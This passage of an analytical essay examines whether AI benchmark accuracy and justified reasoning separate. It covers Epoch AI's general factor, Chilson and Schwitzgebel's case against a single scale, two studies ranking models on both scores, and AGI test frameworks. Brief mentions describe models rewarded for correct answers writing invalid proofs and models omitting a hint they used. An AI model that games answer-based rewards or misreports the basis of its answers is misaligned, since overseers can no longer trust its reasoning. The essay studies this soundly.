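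A general factor also doesn't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. Either one underlying ability improves performance on everything (the "deep" world), or the abilities are separate and scores rise together because developers work on all of them (the "contingent" world). Epoch AI found a weak second component that favoured computer-based tasks over vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored high on it, which Epoch AI treats as slight evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

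DeepSeek found that models rewarded for correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and it trained for proofs separately. This is some evidence that good justification doesn't come automatically with better answers. The factor analyses can't settle whether accuracy and justification separate across models, because none of them includes a score for whether a model's correct answers are justified.

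### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence can't be reduced to one scale without arbitrary choices. An overall score depends on how someone divides the possible tasks into types and how much each type counts, and equally plausible choices could produce a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", combining abilities far above the human level with errors that few people would make.

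The general factor doesn't fully resolve this, because researchers still choose the benchmarks and models, even though the data determine the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests, which may correlate with wider abilities in humans but not in AI systems. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models can score low on its general capability index despite being very good in their own field.

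An overall score is still a reasonable guide to tasks that resemble the benchmarks. In Zhu's data, a single average predicted most of the variation in benchmarks it didn't include. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is a stronger objection to treating the score as a measure of intelligence in general.

Their argument also doesn't show that justification is a separate ability. They define general intelligence as using information to achieve many goals in many environments, so all their dimensions are dimensions of success. "Justified reasoning" may itself cover several abilities. A model could state complete warrants but fail to respond when the data are reversed, or follow the data but leave out a hint it used. Evaluators should check that tests of these abilities give consistent results before reporting a single justification score.

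### Two studies with different rankings

Two of the studies allow a direct comparison of how models rank on accuracy and justification:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Zhang and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | six open-weight models | six agents using five models |
| Justification score | complete warrants | evidence-grounded accuracy |
| Accuracy | 44% to 88% | 87% to 100% |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | −0.54 |
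| Gap among correct answers | 25% to 77% | 36% to 69% |

Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of systems on the two scores. It is 1 if every pair has the same order on both and −1 if every pair has opposite orders. On RGDT-Bench, all 15 pairs had the same order. In the single-cell study, nine pairs had opposite orders, two had the same order, and four were tied on one of the scores.

Some of the agreement between the two scores on RGDT-Bench is built in, because a warrant counts as complete only if the decision is correct. But the models also rank in the same order when the gap is measured only among correct answers. A more convincing explanation is that a model that often misapplies the rules makes more wrong decisions and also has worse grounds for its right ones.

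The negative result is much weaker. With six agents, a tau of −0.54 could easily be due to chance, and Zhang and Li report that it isn't statistically significant. Three agents tied at 100% accuracy, and Sonnet 5 appears twice, in two harnesses. Without Haiku 4.5, tau would be about −0.25. The order stayed reversed under the stricter measure that requires an agent to flag missing evidence, but the scores on it were all close together.

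Differences in prior knowledge are still a plausible reason for the rankings to differ. RGDT-Bench puts the rules and facts in the prompt, so a model gains little from knowing more. In the single-cell study, a model that knew more biology could answer more questions without the data. Among the Claude models, Sonnet 5 was the most accurate without data and followed reversed evidence least often, while Haiku was the least accurate and followed it most often. If this explanation is right, accuracy and evidence-grounded accuracy should rank the agents more similarly when the gene names are hidden.

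The gap among correct answers can be large whether or not the rankings agree. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Correct and justified | Gap among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| B | 75 | 45 | 40% |
| C | 90 | 63 | 30% |

The rankings agree perfectly, but even the best model lacks a justification for 30% of its correct answers. Conversely, three models could each have a gap of 1% or 2% and still rank differently on the two scores, because the models' scores are so close together. The ranking helps someone choose a model, but deciding whether to rely on a particular answer requires knowing the gap.

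### What broad test suites include

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, propose a framework that divides general intelligence into ten faculties. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Burnell and Kelly (2026), defines learning as acquiring knowledge through experience and instruction, and reasoning as drawing valid conclusions through logical inference. These definitions are close to means-ends learning and justified reasoning, so the framework could support a comparison like the one in Campbell and Fiske's table.

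However, a system can give a valid conclusion without having inferred it. Whether the framework covers justification depends on the tests, which Google launched a public competition to build. Tests of metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking, could measure whether a model correctly reports why it gave an answer.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human psychological tests in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. None of the ten areas tests whether a system's answers rest on the reasons it gives. The areas come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, whose divisions Ilić and Gignac couldn't recover from models' scores. The ten scores are still useful for describing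 a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they may not correspond to ten separate abilities.

Most benchmarks don't publish enough information to check whether the two scores separate. Zhu cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Spearman's correction requires an estimate of each score's reliability, which nobody can calculate without repeated runs or some other estimate of error.
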